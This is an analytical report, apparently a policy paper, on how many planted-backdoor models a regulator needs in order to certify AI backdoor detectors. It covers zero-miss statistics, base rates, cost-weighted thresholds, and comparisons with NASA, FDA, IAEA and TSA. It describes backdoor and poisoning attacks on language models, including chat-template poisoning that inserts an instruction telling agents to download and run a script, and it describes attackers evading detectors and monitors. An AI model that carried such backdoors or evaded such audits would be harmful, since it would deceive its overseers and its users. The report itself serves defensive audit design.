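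Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, complains that US military programmes often set a single required rate and ignore the risk to the producer. Suppose a contract requires a system to succeed 90% of the time, and testers run 50 trials and allow one failure. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would pass this test only 28% of the time. Truett recommends setting one rate that should normally pass and another that should normally fail. If these are 90% and 80%, with a 10% risk of error on each side, testers need 86 trials and can allow 12 failures.

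The same plan would work for a backdoor detector, and a method with a true detection rate of 90% is much more likely to pass it than to pass a zero-miss test. But passing shows only that the detection rate is at least 80%, at 90% confidence, so a regulator that adopts the plan can't advertise a 90% detection rate as the guarantee. Auditors can use the 90% rate only to judge whether a method is good enough to be worth paying to test.

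The regulator should first decide which detection rate it must rule out, because this protects the public. It can then make the test as large as its budget allows, so that fewer good methods fail. If the budget covers only 59 models and the regulator needs to prove a detection rate of at least 95%, it should expect most methods with a true rate of 97% to fail at the first attempt, and it will come under pressure to allow retakes.

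### When 56 models are not 56 trials

All the formulas so far assume independent trials. Testers rarely build sets of models that meet this assumption, because planting one behaviour several times takes less work than inventing a new one for each model. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four ways. An auditor that doesn't know how to look for one behaviour will probably miss it in all four models.

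If a method found the hidden behaviour in all 56 models, and the models were independent, the result would support a true detection rate of at least 95%. At the other extreme, if the method always detected a behaviour in either all four models that had it or none of them, the test would contain only 14 trials, and a perfect score would support a rate of at least 81%.

Statisticians describe the cases in between with the correlation ρ between results in the same group, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for results that always agree. Kaur uses the standard formula for how much information a grouped sample loses:

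effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each group. For the 56 models, m is 4, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of about 22. Kaur warns against putting that figure into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of real trials, and instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the detection rate vary from one behaviour to another. It gives the following bounds for a perfect score on 56 models.

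| Correlation between models with the same behaviour | Detection rate supported by 56 out of 56 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 81% |

The tester has to estimate the correlation, which is hard with only 14 groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with grouped questions and found that the normal approximation remained unreliable for small samples even with the usual correction for groups. Only a Bayesian model built around the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every size they tried. A regulator without a statistician could choose one model at random from each group and count only those, which wastes some information but is easy to defend.

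The AuditBench models share training methods as well as behaviours. The training method also had a large effect on the auditing agent's success, and Sheshadri and colleagues used only four combinations of methods. Anyone predicting the agent's success on models trained in a fifth way therefore has only four training combinations to learn from.

Repeated runs add even less precision than they seem to. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, or 896 runs per tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of the runs where it had only chat. The margin of error on that rate would be about ±3 percentage points if all 896 runs were independent, and about ±25 points if the behaviour alone decided whether a run succeeded. The true margin is somewhere between the two.

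The scanner's bound of 76% is too generous for the same reason. The 41 models came from seven base models, and many differed only in fine-tuning method and random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). The 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, for example, combined four fine-tuning methods with three seeds. The scanner caught all 12, but only four of the six versions of a small Qwen model. All five misses were in three of the seven base models. Seven base models are too few to tell how much of this clustering was chance.

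The choice of what counts as one trial can change the result even when the data stay the same. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an automated evaluator that raised no false alarms on 20 components with nothing to find, which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives no false alarms in 54 trials and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 trials and treats the 54 as extra description. This is the right choice because results from the same component are likely to agree.

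Kaur gives an example of incomplete published figures. The report Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model said that four of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report did not say how many of those were harmful. Since users receive individual responses, a reader would want a bound on the share of responses that are harmful, but can calculate one only for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response.

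In a test with planted backdoors, the natural unit to count as a trial is one complete audit of one model. An auditor who sends 2,000 prompts to a model and then reaches a verdict has completed one trial, because each prompt may depend on the replies to earlier ones. The tester gets the most from a fixed budget by planting 59 different backdoors once each, rather than a few backdoors many times.

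### Guaranteeing every family

A method can meet a bound on the overall detection rate while doing poorly on one family of backdoors, if it does well on the others. Suppose the tester plants 12 backdoors from each of five families and the method finds all 60. The regulator can claim an overall detection rate of at least 95%. For any one family, though, the method has found 12 out of 12, so the regulator can only claim a rate of at least 78%.

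Proving a 95% detection rate for one backdoor family takes 59 plants. Testing five families takes 295, but a regulator that treats the results as five separate guarantees may underestimate its risk of error. If a method's true rate is just under 95% in all five families, it has about a 22% chance of detecting all 59 plants in at least one family and wrongly passing that test.

To be 95% confident that all five family guarantees are true together, the regulator can divide the permitted 5% error equally among the families. Each family gets 1%, so the condition becomes 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.01. This requires 90 plants per family with no misses, or 450 in all. The 12 families in the coding example would each need 107, or 1,284 in all.

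A regulator could use just 295 plants, 59 in each of the five families, if it passed only methods that missed none. A method with a detection rate below 95% in even one family would have at most a 5% chance of detecting all 59 of that family's plants. The extra 155 plants let the regulator approve a method for some families and not others. That may well be worth the extra testing, since a scanner that relies on memorised poison should not have to detect edited neurons before anyone can use it.

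Both versions would usually fail a good method. A method with a true detection rate of 99% in every family has a 5% chance of detecting all 295 plants, and about a 1% chance of detecting all 450. If the regulator approves families one at a time, the same method has a 40% chance of passing each 90-plant test. Allowing one miss per family raises the number of plants required in each from 90 to 130.

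Lowering the required detection rate for each family greatly reduces the number of plants needed. Proving a rate of at least 80% in all five families, with the same joint confidence, takes 21 plants per family, or 105 in total. This may be a better use of money than proving an overall rate of 95%, because an attacker can choose the family where the method is weakest.

Making even 450 models with planted backdoors is realistic when the models are small or medium-sized, as Hughes and colleagues made about 800 for ToxScreen. But 450 is far more than the 12 test models in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, and it doesn't include the clean controls.

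### Which backdoors the guarantee covers

A confidence bound applies to the population from which the tester drew the planted backdoors. The calculation is valid only if the tester writes down that population, including the backdoor families, the range of training settings and how often each should appear, and then draws from it at random. If the tester picks backdoors by hand, the formulas still produce a bound, but it is unclear what population it applies to.

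The 41 fixed-reply models share one backdoor, so the scanner's 76% bound applies at best to other models with that backdoor that were built in similar ways. The 41 models count as only one example when judging how well the scanner detects other triggers and behaviours.

Kaur shows why a larger test does not solve this problem. A clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. All the failures could be in a region that the test almost never samples, so the bound applies to real use only if someone also shows that real inputs are like the test inputs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* gives the same warning about its own result, calling it "not a guarantee for unseen component classes".

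The problem is worse with backdoors, because attackers look for the cases a method misses. Suppose a method finds every backdoor except those in one family, which makes up 2% of the planted population. Its true detection rate on that population is 98%, and it has a 30% chance of finding 59 out of 59. Against an attacker who knows about the gap and uses that family, its detection rate is zero. If the tester never thought to include the family, the method could pass a test of any size.

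*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a general scheme for certifying AI systems. A public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the certificate covers. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate within that range. Levy and Perl say no major AI law or framework yet specifies an acceptable probability of failure. Their test treats failures as random accidents, as aviation standards do, and does not cover deliberate attacks.

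A regulator can borrow the first step for backdoors by publishing the population next to the pass mark. The assumption that failures are random accidents does not carry over, because an attacker plants a backdoor deliberately. It is reasonable for a camera that misreads a road sign in fog, since fog occurs regardless of the camera's weaknesses.

The four secret families in the coding example give only a weak guarantee, because each family counts as one trial, however many models it contains. If a method does well on all four, the regulator can be 95% confident only that it would do well on at least 47% of similar families. To raise that figure to 95%, the method would have to do well on all of 59 secret families drawn at random from a list of every family an attacker might use, and nobody has such a list.

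## Choosing the number from base rates and costs

A regulator that can prove a detection rate of 80%, 90% or 95% still has to decide which of these is high enough. That depends on how many of the submitted models have backdoors and how much harm a missed backdoor and a false alarm each cause.

### What a flag or a clean result means

Bayes' rule determines how much an audit result should change the probability that a model has a backdoor, and the easiest way to apply it is to count models. Suppose auditors test 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, using a method with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. They flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models have backdoors. They clear the other 94,915 models, including 10 with backdoors.

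The table compares this with a group in which 1 model in 10 has a backdoor.

| | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 of 100 | 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Clean models flagged | 4,995 of 99,900 | 4,500 of 90,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.8% | 67% |
| Chance that a cleared model has a backdoor | 1 in 9,500 (0.01%) | 1 in 87 (1.2%) |

The method works equally well in both columns. A developer in the first group could truthfully advertise a model as 99.99% likely to be clean, but it was already 99.9% likely to be clean before the audit.

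### A claim that does not need the base rate

The regulator can avoid this problem by describing how much the audit changes the odds. A 1 in 10 chance of a backdoor is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To update the odds after a clean result, multiply them by its likelihood ratio, which compares how often backdoored and clean models get that result:

likelihood ratio = (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate) = 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105

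Whatever the base rate, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.105, which is the same as dividing them by about 9.5. For example, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 85.5, and odds of 1 to 999 become 1 to about 9,500.

The factor by which a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor depends mostly on the detection rate. With a false positive rate of 5%, it is 4.75 for a detection rate of 80%, 9.5 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 95 for 99%. At a detection rate of 90%, raising the false positive rate to 20% only lowers the factor from 9.5 to 8, but it makes a flag much weaker evidence of a backdoor. A flag then multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 18.

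For a real method, the regulator should calculate the factor from the confidence bounds. The observed rates for Microsoft's scanner on fixed replies give a factor of 8.2, but its bounds of 76% for detection and 21% for false alarms support a factor of only 3.3.

Likelihood ratios also help with audits that have more than two possible verdicts. When GPT-6 Astra looked for edited neurons, it returned "undetermined" for 27% of the edited models and 99% of the clean ones, so that verdict divides the odds that a model was edited by 3.6. Claude Opus 5.5 returned "clean" for 41% of the edited models and 93% of the clean ones, so that verdict divides the odds by only 2.3. On that test set, "undetermined" from Astra was stronger evidence that a model was clean than "clean" from Opus.

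All these factors are correct only if the method finds real backdoors as often as planted ones. Yan and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly when an attacker trains the model more or less intensively than the testers did. If a method found 90% of planted backdoors in qualification testing but finds only 40% of the backdoors attackers use, a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by 1.6 instead of 9.5.

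### How common real backdoors are

There is very little evidence on the real base rates of backdoors. Most of it comes from scans of public repositories, and most of those scans looked for ordinary malware or tampered files rather than behaviour a model had learned.

In the largest and newest scan, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. All five used GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, which makes the rate among them one in 45,000.

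In all five, the attackers used the chat template, a small program in the file that formats the conversation before the model reads it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the template in three of them activated when the user typed "What is". It then inserted a fake instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To a user, this looks just like a backdoor with a trigger, but a detector that examines the weights would miss it because the trigger is not in them.

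The other two files had Windows malware attached to the end. Their owner uploaded them with harmless templates, then changed the templates a few days later so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the malware. Anyone who checked only the templates on the day of upload would have cleared both files.

In an earlier search, Hodgkinson (*Trust at Inference Time*) examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026, found none that were poisoned, and called template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". The rise from zero to five poisoned models in ten months does not establish a trend, because all five came from just two accounts.

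Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a much higher figure from a study by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or nearly 1 in 2,500. Some model formats can run code when a user opens the file, and attackers exploit this as they would with any other infected download. The figure is almost no guide to how many models have learned a hidden behaviour.

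*CLIBE* (2024) looked for learned backdoors in 49 text models from Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads a month. Its detector makes a small change to a model's weights to push the model towards one answer, then checks whether it gives that answer unusually consistently. The detector flagged three models. In its own tests, the false positive rate was mostly between 0% and 7.5%, so 49 clean models could easily have produced two or three flags.

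After further tests, one of the three, a model that detects toxic comments, still looked very suspicious. It misclassified 96% of a set of test sentences containing one type of trigger, and it had more than 190,000 downloads in a month. The researchers suspected a backdoor and told Hugging Face, which suggested raising it on the site's forum, but the model may instead have learned an accidental shortcut. Even if the backdoor is real, one in 49 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 9%. Popular text classifiers from 2024 also may not resemble the models a regulator will see.

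Individual cases are just as hard to count. The clearest is the text that a security researcher planted in public code and DeepSeek then used to train R1. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 writes more vulnerable code when a prompt contains certain politically sensitive topics. This looks like a backdoor, with a trigger and a harmful behaviour, but the pattern alone does not show that anyone planted it. Other cases may never become public because, as Banerjee points out, victims of sabotage are reluctant to say their systems were compromised.

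Poisoning studies show how little training data an attacker might need to corrupt. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's early training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later training. For a simple attack that made the model useless, 0.001% was enough. Planting a universal jailbreak through human feedback took much more, about 5% of the data. These figures help a regulator judge which attacks are practical, but they don't show how many people have tried them.

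### Downloaded models and frontier models

A base rate from Hugging Face should not be applied to a frontier developer's own models, because the likely attackers are different. Anyone can upload a file to a public repository. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to attack frontier models, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. They expect few attacks from ordinary criminals, who can make more money with less effort from ransomware or stolen data. The Hugging Face cases are consistent with this, since the malware stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency, and the attackers used a template instead of poisoning a model.

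There are also far too few frontier models to measure a base rate. If a perfect audit had examined 100 of them and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The models are not independent either, since several developers may collect the same poisoned web page.

A developer's data filters may not keep the base rate low. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment with an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which the filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what the backdoored behaviour looked like. It still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

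For a frontier model, estimating the base rate of backdoors means judging attackers' motives and the developer's security. The rate may also change once attackers learn what the audit can catch. A regulator would do better to test its pass mark against a range of base rates, perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, than to defend a single figure.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The pass mark should also reflect how much harm each kind of error does. The expected cost of errors for each model audited is:

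expected cost = b × (1 − D) × M + (1 − b) × F × A

Here b is the base rate, D is the detection rate, F is the false positive rate, M is the average cost of a miss, and A is the cost of a false alarm. The average for M includes backdoors nobody ever uses.

Two hypothetical uses both have a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The first is a downloaded model that sorts a company's customer emails. A missed backdoor costs $200,000, and a false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time. The second is a coding agent that banks and government agencies use to write much of their software. A missed backdoor costs $100 billion, because users would have to recheck or rewrite everything the agent had written. A false alarm costs $20 million in delay. Audits for both uses rely on the same imaginary detector, which has four possible thresholds.

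| Detection rate | False positive rate | Expected cost, email sorter | Expected cost, coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | No audit | $200 | $100 million |
| 70% | 1% | $110 | $30.2 million |
| 90% | 5% | $270 | $11.0 million |
| 97% | 20% | $1,005 | $7.0 million |
| 99% | 40% | $2,000 | $9.0 million |

The best pass mark for the email sorter is a 70% detection rate with at most 1% false alarms. Requiring 90% would be worse than having no audit, because the company would spend more on false alarms than it saved by catching backdoors. For the coding agent, the best mark is 97%, even though the audit would then wrongly flag one clean model in five.

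The low-stakes mark does not necessarily take fewer models to test. Showing a 70% detection rate takes only nine planted models with no misses, while showing 97% takes 99. But showing a false positive rate below 1% takes 299 clean controls with no false alarms.

The base rate in this example is a guess, but the regulator can work out how much the guess matters. Moving to a more sensitive threshold is worthwhile when:

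b ÷ (1 − b) > (increase in F × A) ÷ (increase in D × M)

For the coding agent, going from 90% to 97% detection adds 15 percentage points of false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if the share of models with a backdoor exceeds (0.15 × $20 million) ÷ (0.07 × $100 billion), or about 1 in 2,300. Going from 97% to 99% is worthwhile only if the share exceeds about 1 in 500. The regulator only has to decide whether the base rate is above or below these two figures, which is easier than estimating it. As the base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the best pass mark rises from 90% to 99%.

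Changing the cost of a miss has almost the same effect as changing the base rate, and the cost is nearly as uncertain. Because the developer bears most of the cost of false alarms and the public bears most of the harm from missed backdoors, a developer setting its own threshold would probably choose one with few false alarms. This is a good reason for the regulator to set the threshold.

### Screening first, then confirming

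A false alarm is expensive if it delays a release, but much cheaper if it only leads to another test. In a two-stage audit, a sensitive screen flags anything suspicious, and a slower test then examines the flagged models. A model fails only if both stages flag it. If the stages make their errors independently:

- overall detection rate = D₁ × D₂
- overall false positive rate = F₁ × F₂

Suppose the coding agent's auditor screens with the most sensitive threshold, which has 99% detection and 40% false alarms. The confirmation test catches 98% of the backdoored models it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. Together they detect 97% of backdoored models, the same as the best single threshold, and wrongly flag 2% of clean ones, a tenth as many. If each confirmation costs $500,000, the expected cost falls from $7.0 million to about $3.6 million.

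When backdoors are rare, most confirmed flags are still false. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 4.6% of confirmed flags are real, compared with 0.5% for the single test at 97%. At a base rate of 1 in 10, 84% of confirmed flags are real.

The second stage can only lower the detection rate, because it tests only the models that the screen flagged. A confirmation test with very few false alarms can still be a bad choice. GPT-6 Astra raised almost no false alarms on unedited models, but it identified only 73% of the edited ones. If the audit released every model that Astra could not confirm as tampered, it would detect only 72% of tampered models, even with a screen that detected 99%.

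*CLIBE* scanned 49 models and flagged three. It then tested the flagged models on sentences with three kinds of trigger, and two of the models made hardly any mistakes. This is good evidence that those two don't have backdoors with these kinds of trigger, but either could still have one with a different kind. A rule should not treat failure to reproduce a backdoor as proof that the flag was false.

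For a downloaded copy of a known model, comparing its weights with the original's is a better confirmation test, though it would not reveal poisoning in the original.

The formulas are too optimistic if both stages make the same mistakes. For instance, the screen may flag a clean model that has an accidental shortcut, and the confirmation test may then find a working trigger in it. If the first stage flags every clean model that the second would flag, the overall false positive rate in the example is 5% instead of 2%. The tester should therefore run the full sequence on the planted models and clean controls, and apply the pass mark to the final verdict.

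### When a miss could be catastrophic

Some people will object that no pass mark below 100% is high enough if a backdoor could cause a catastrophe. Banerjee and Aarne describe a future in which a foreign intelligence service has poisoned a coding agent that writes most new American software, and attackers use flaws in that software to get into banks, military systems and power stations. If the harm from a missed backdoor is unlimited, so is the expected harm at any detection rate below 100%, but no test of a finite number of models can prove a rate of 100%.

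The objection is right that the expected-cost rule becomes useless if the cost is unlimited. An audit that detects 50% of planted backdoors and one that detects 99% would then have the same infinite expected cost, even though the 99% audit is plainly better. The only way to avoid the cost altogether is to refuse every model. There may be a case for that, but its supporters should argue for a ban and weigh what people would lose by it, instead of setting a pass mark that no method can meet.

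A very large but finite cost gives more useful answers. If a miss would cost $10 trillion, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the audit catches 99% of backdoors, each release carries an expected loss of about $100 million. The benefits of a widely used model might justify that. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the loss is $1 billion per release, and the regulator would want much better evidence of the benefits.

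The more practical reply is that the audit does not have to be the only safeguard. Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is sufficient and recommend combining audits with filters, continuous monitoring and checks on where data and models came from. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, because they assume developers may never be certain a model is free of backdoors.

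Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a clean audit reduces the chance of a backdoor to 1 in 9,500. If monitoring would stop nine in ten attacks, the chance that the model has a backdoor that monitoring would fail to stop is about 1 in 95,000. To get the same reduction from the audit alone, its detection rate would have to rise from 90% to 99%, which is probably much harder. The calculation assumes that monitoring works as well against backdoors the audit misses as against others, but a skilled attacker would try to build a backdoor that evades both.

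Limits on what a model may do reduce the damage from an attack whether or not anyone notices it. A missed backdoor would do less damage in a coding agent that cannot change live banking software without human approval, so that agent's pass mark can be lower. These limits are much harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, which may have to act before anyone can intervene. If no achievable detection rate brings the expected loss below the benefit, the regulator should refuse that use even if the model passes its audit.

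## Pass marks in other regulated fields

Regulators in other fields have already set minimum detection rates. NASA expects its inspectors to find 90% of cracks of a stated size. A laboratory HIV test must be shown to detect at least 99% of infections, while a home COVID-19 test can pass with 70%. A backdoor regulator can't simply copy one of these figures, because each depends on what happens after a miss and on whether the target can change to avoid detection.

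### Cracks in spacecraft

Inspectors use dyes, X-rays, ultrasound and electric currents to look for cracks in metal parts without damaging them. NASA's *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023) sets the rules wherever the agency wants a measured probability of detection. The usual requirement is "90/95", which means a detection probability of at least 90%, shown with 95% confidence.

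This requirement always refers to a crack of a particular size. To find the size, testers make specimens with cracks of many sizes, record which ones the inspectors find, and fit a curve:

probability of detection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × ln a))

Here a is the crack size, and the testers choose β₀ and β₁ to fit the results. If inspectors find half of the 1 mm cracks and 90% of the 2 mm cracks, the curve predicts that they will find 99% of 4 mm cracks and 10% of 0.5 mm cracks. The 90/95 size is the size where the lower confidence bound on the curve reaches 90%, so it would be somewhat above 2 mm. Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* describes software for these calculations. The software also shows how many more false alarms inspectors would raise if they tried to find smaller cracks.

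The 29-of-29 demonstration is a cheaper alternative. An inspector examines 29 cracks of about the same size and must find all of them to pass. This is the zero-miss rule for a 90% detection rate. NASA also publishes standard crack sizes for common inspection methods, so most inspectors do not need a demonstration of their own. NASA describes these sizes as conservative because most trained and certified inspectors should achieve at least 90/95 on them.

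Spacecraft engineers can accept a detection rate of 90% because they do not rely on inspection alone. They assume that a part has a crack of the standard size, in the worst place and at the worst angle, and show that it would still survive its service life. A missed crack of that size should therefore be harmless. Larger cracks can be dangerous, but inspectors find them more often.

The history of the standard sizes shows why it helps to record the reasons for a new pass mark. NASA traces the sizes to the Space Shuttle programme of the early 1970s, and probably to a series of contractors' tests that C.R. Bishop of Rockwell International analysed in a 1973 report, but it calls the account of their exact origin anecdotal. The 90% seems to be a convention that engineers found practical, not the result of a risk calculation. ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for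 Spaceflight Hardware* reports that the agency is now asking whether it can drop some inspections without adding risk, which is harder to answer when nobody wrote down the reasons for the original numbers.

Cracks form where the metal is weak or heavily loaded, regardless of the inspection method, so results on well-made specimens should hold for years.

A regulator could also set a target size for backdoors, such as any that work on at least 10% of triggered inputs. But NASA can test at one crack size and assume that inspectors will find larger cracks more easily, while Yan and colleagues showed that more reliable backdoors are not always easier to find. NASA also designs parts to survive cracks that inspectors miss. That precaution applies better to AI models, where limits on what a model may do without human approval serve the same purpose.

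The US Department of Defense has a similar method but does not make it binding. The foreword to its handbook, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), says that the handbook cannot be cited as a requirement and that a contractor told to follow it "does not have to comply".

### HIV tests and home COVID-19 tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets minimum sensitivity and specificity for some medical tests. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. FDA's *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Serological Diagnostic and Supplemental Tests* (2022) requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for both to be at least 99%, or at least 98% for tests used only at the point of care, such as in a clinic.

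Showing a sensitivity of 99% takes a large study. FDA does not set a minimum number of samples, but using a two-sided interval, a test would need 368 infected samples if it missed none and about 720 if it missed two.

During the consultation, one commenter asked FDA to accept an observed rate of 99% with a lower bound of only 95%. That proposal would have passed a test that detected 198 of 200 infections, since its lower bound is about 96%. FDA refused because the change could allow tests that gave many more people wrong results. Among 10,000 infected people, a test with a true sensitivity of 99% misses 100, and one with 95% misses 500. Some of the people missed would go without treatment and could infect others.

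The FDA based its number on the tests already on sale. Other commenters had objected that no approved test performed at 99%, but the agency replied that all the approved tests had met the criterion in their main clinical studies. It conceded that a test may do worse in ordinary use.

This is a good way to choose a pass mark when the existing tests are good, because it stops anyone from replacing them with something worse. It is much less helpful for backdoors. The lower bound for Microsoft's scanner is 76% for a single backdoor. A regulator that adopted 76% because it is achievable would still not know whether that detection rate was high enough.

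FDA has asked for much less from COVID-19 tests. During the pandemic, its *Template for Developers of Molecular and Antigen Diagnostic COVID-19 Tests* recommended that a home test agree with a sensitive laboratory test on at least 80% of positive samples and 98% of negative ones. The study could stop once it had 30 of each. A permanent rule for home tests followed in July 2026. It requires the lower bound for positive samples to be above 70%, according to CustomsMobile's *Title 21*, an unofficial copy of the regulations. For tests used by health professionals outside a laboratory, the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Classification of the Simple Point-of-Care Device* (2026) gives a lower bound of at least 80%, or 70% with extra precautions.

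The table shows what each rule would demand of a study with 30 positive samples.

| Test | Requirement for positive samples | Finds needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Home COVID-19 test, emergency template | Observed rate of at least 80% | 24 |
| Home COVID-19 test, July 2026 rule | Lower bound above 70% | 27 |
| Professional COVID-19 test, June 2026 rule | Lower bound of at least 80% | 29 |
| Laboratory HIV test | Lower bound of at least 99% | Impossible with 30 |

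The July rule is stricter than the emergency template because its 70% applies to the lower bound, while the template's 80% applies to the observed rate. Anyone comparing pass marks has to check which of the two they apply to. The template's 98% for negative samples also applies to the observed rate, so a small study can meet it with weak evidence. With only 30 negative samples, the test would have to get all 30 right, and even that would only support a true rate of at least about 88%.

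FDA allows COVID-19 tests to miss more infections because it requires precautions against missed cases. A home test may have to label its negative results presumptive, and its instructions may tell users to test again. FDA's emergency template recommends the presumptive label for any test that agrees with the laboratory result on fewer than 95% of positive samples. A backdoor regulator could likewise tie the wording of an audit result to the method's detection rate, so that a method that misses more backdoors supports only a weaker claim about the model.

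Repeat testing is less useful for backdoor audits than for viral infections. The amount of virus often rises during an infection, so a second swab two days later can detect an infection that the first one missed. But a model's weights stay the same between audits, so a scanner that missed a backdoor once will probably miss it again.

FDA also asks for evidence from the people who will use the product. For home tests, ordinary users collect and test their own samples, and the template excludes anyone with medical or laboratory training from the preliminary usability study. By contrast, most published results for backdoor detectors come from the researchers who invented them. A regulator should qualify the auditing firm that will do the work, using the firm's own staff and normal time limits.

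Mutations can make a test for a virus less sensitive, but they aren't designed to defeat it, so FDA can deal with the problem by monitoring. Makers of COVID-19 tests must keep checking for new variants, and the label must name the strain that was dominant during the study. In emergencies, eCFR's *Simple point-of-care device* also requires manufacturers to have their tests run on new reference samples within 30 days of FDA announcing that the samples are available, and to put the results on the label within 60 days.

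A regulator could similarly require qualified auditors to be retested within a month of researchers publishing a new kind of backdoor, using examples of it. This would close known gaps fairly quickly. Unlike a virus, however, an attacker can keep a new method secret, and retesting would not help against that.

### Plutonium and enriched uranium

The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons, starts from the harm it wants to prevent. Its 2022 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

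The agency also needs to detect a diversion in time. The glossary estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. It would need 1 to 3 months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check separated plutonium more often than used fuel.

A typical IAEA target is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a set period. The IAEA tailors these targets to each state and keeps them in internal documents, so there is no single public pass mark. Its safeguards glossary gives the example of an inspection of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects, such as a dummy in place of a fuel assembly.

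A 50% chance of detection can still leave a state likely to be caught, because it must complete several steps to get a bomb. It might divert used fuel, extract the plutonium and then turn it into metal. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of these three steps, they would catch the state 87.5% of the time. The agency also counts on the risk of discovery to deter states from trying, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

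Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and a state replaces four of them with dummies to obtain 8 kg. If the inspectors measure cans chosen at random, the chance that they miss all four is:

C(196, n) ÷ C(200, n)

Here n is the number of cans the inspectors measure, and C(200, n) is the number of ways to choose them. Measuring 87 cans gives a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the state took only one can, the same inspection would find the dummy 43.5% of the time. A detection probability therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies how much missing material it applies to.

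The state could instead take half the plutonium from each of eight cans. Inspectors who measured 50 cans would then have a 90% chance of including an altered one, but they would need instruments that can tell a half-full can from a full one.

The IAEA expects states to adapt to its safeguards and plans for this. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's assumption that a state plans a diversion of nuclear material for "minimal risk of discovery". The IAEA lists ways to hide a diversion, including falsified records, dummy fuel, obstacles to inspectors' access and material borrowed from another site for the inspection.

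Random sampling works against such an opponent because the state does not know which cans the inspectors will measure. The 90% chance of detection holds whichever four cans the state replaces, as long as measuring a dummy reveals it. An auditor can't sample backdoor triggers this way because no list of possible triggers is short enough to sample.

The IAEA's way of stating a target suits backdoor audits better. A regulator could define a significant harm, such as a flaw that gives an outsider control of a bank's systems, and require audits to find backdoors capable of causing it. It could also set the deadline for finding them according to how the developer releases the model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if a later audit finds a backdoor, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the whole audit of a model with public weights has to come before release.

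### Weapons at airport checkpoints

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) keeps its required detection rates secret, along with most of its test results. Most public information about them comes from leaks. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

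The screeners stopped 3 of 70 attempts, or 4%. Allowing for chance, their true detection rate on attempts like these was probably no higher than 11%. A test of 70 items is far too small to prove a rate of 99%, but it was large enough to show that the checkpoints were failing. A backdoor regulator that cannot afford hundreds of planted models can therefore use small covert tests to identify bad auditors, but not to certify good ones.

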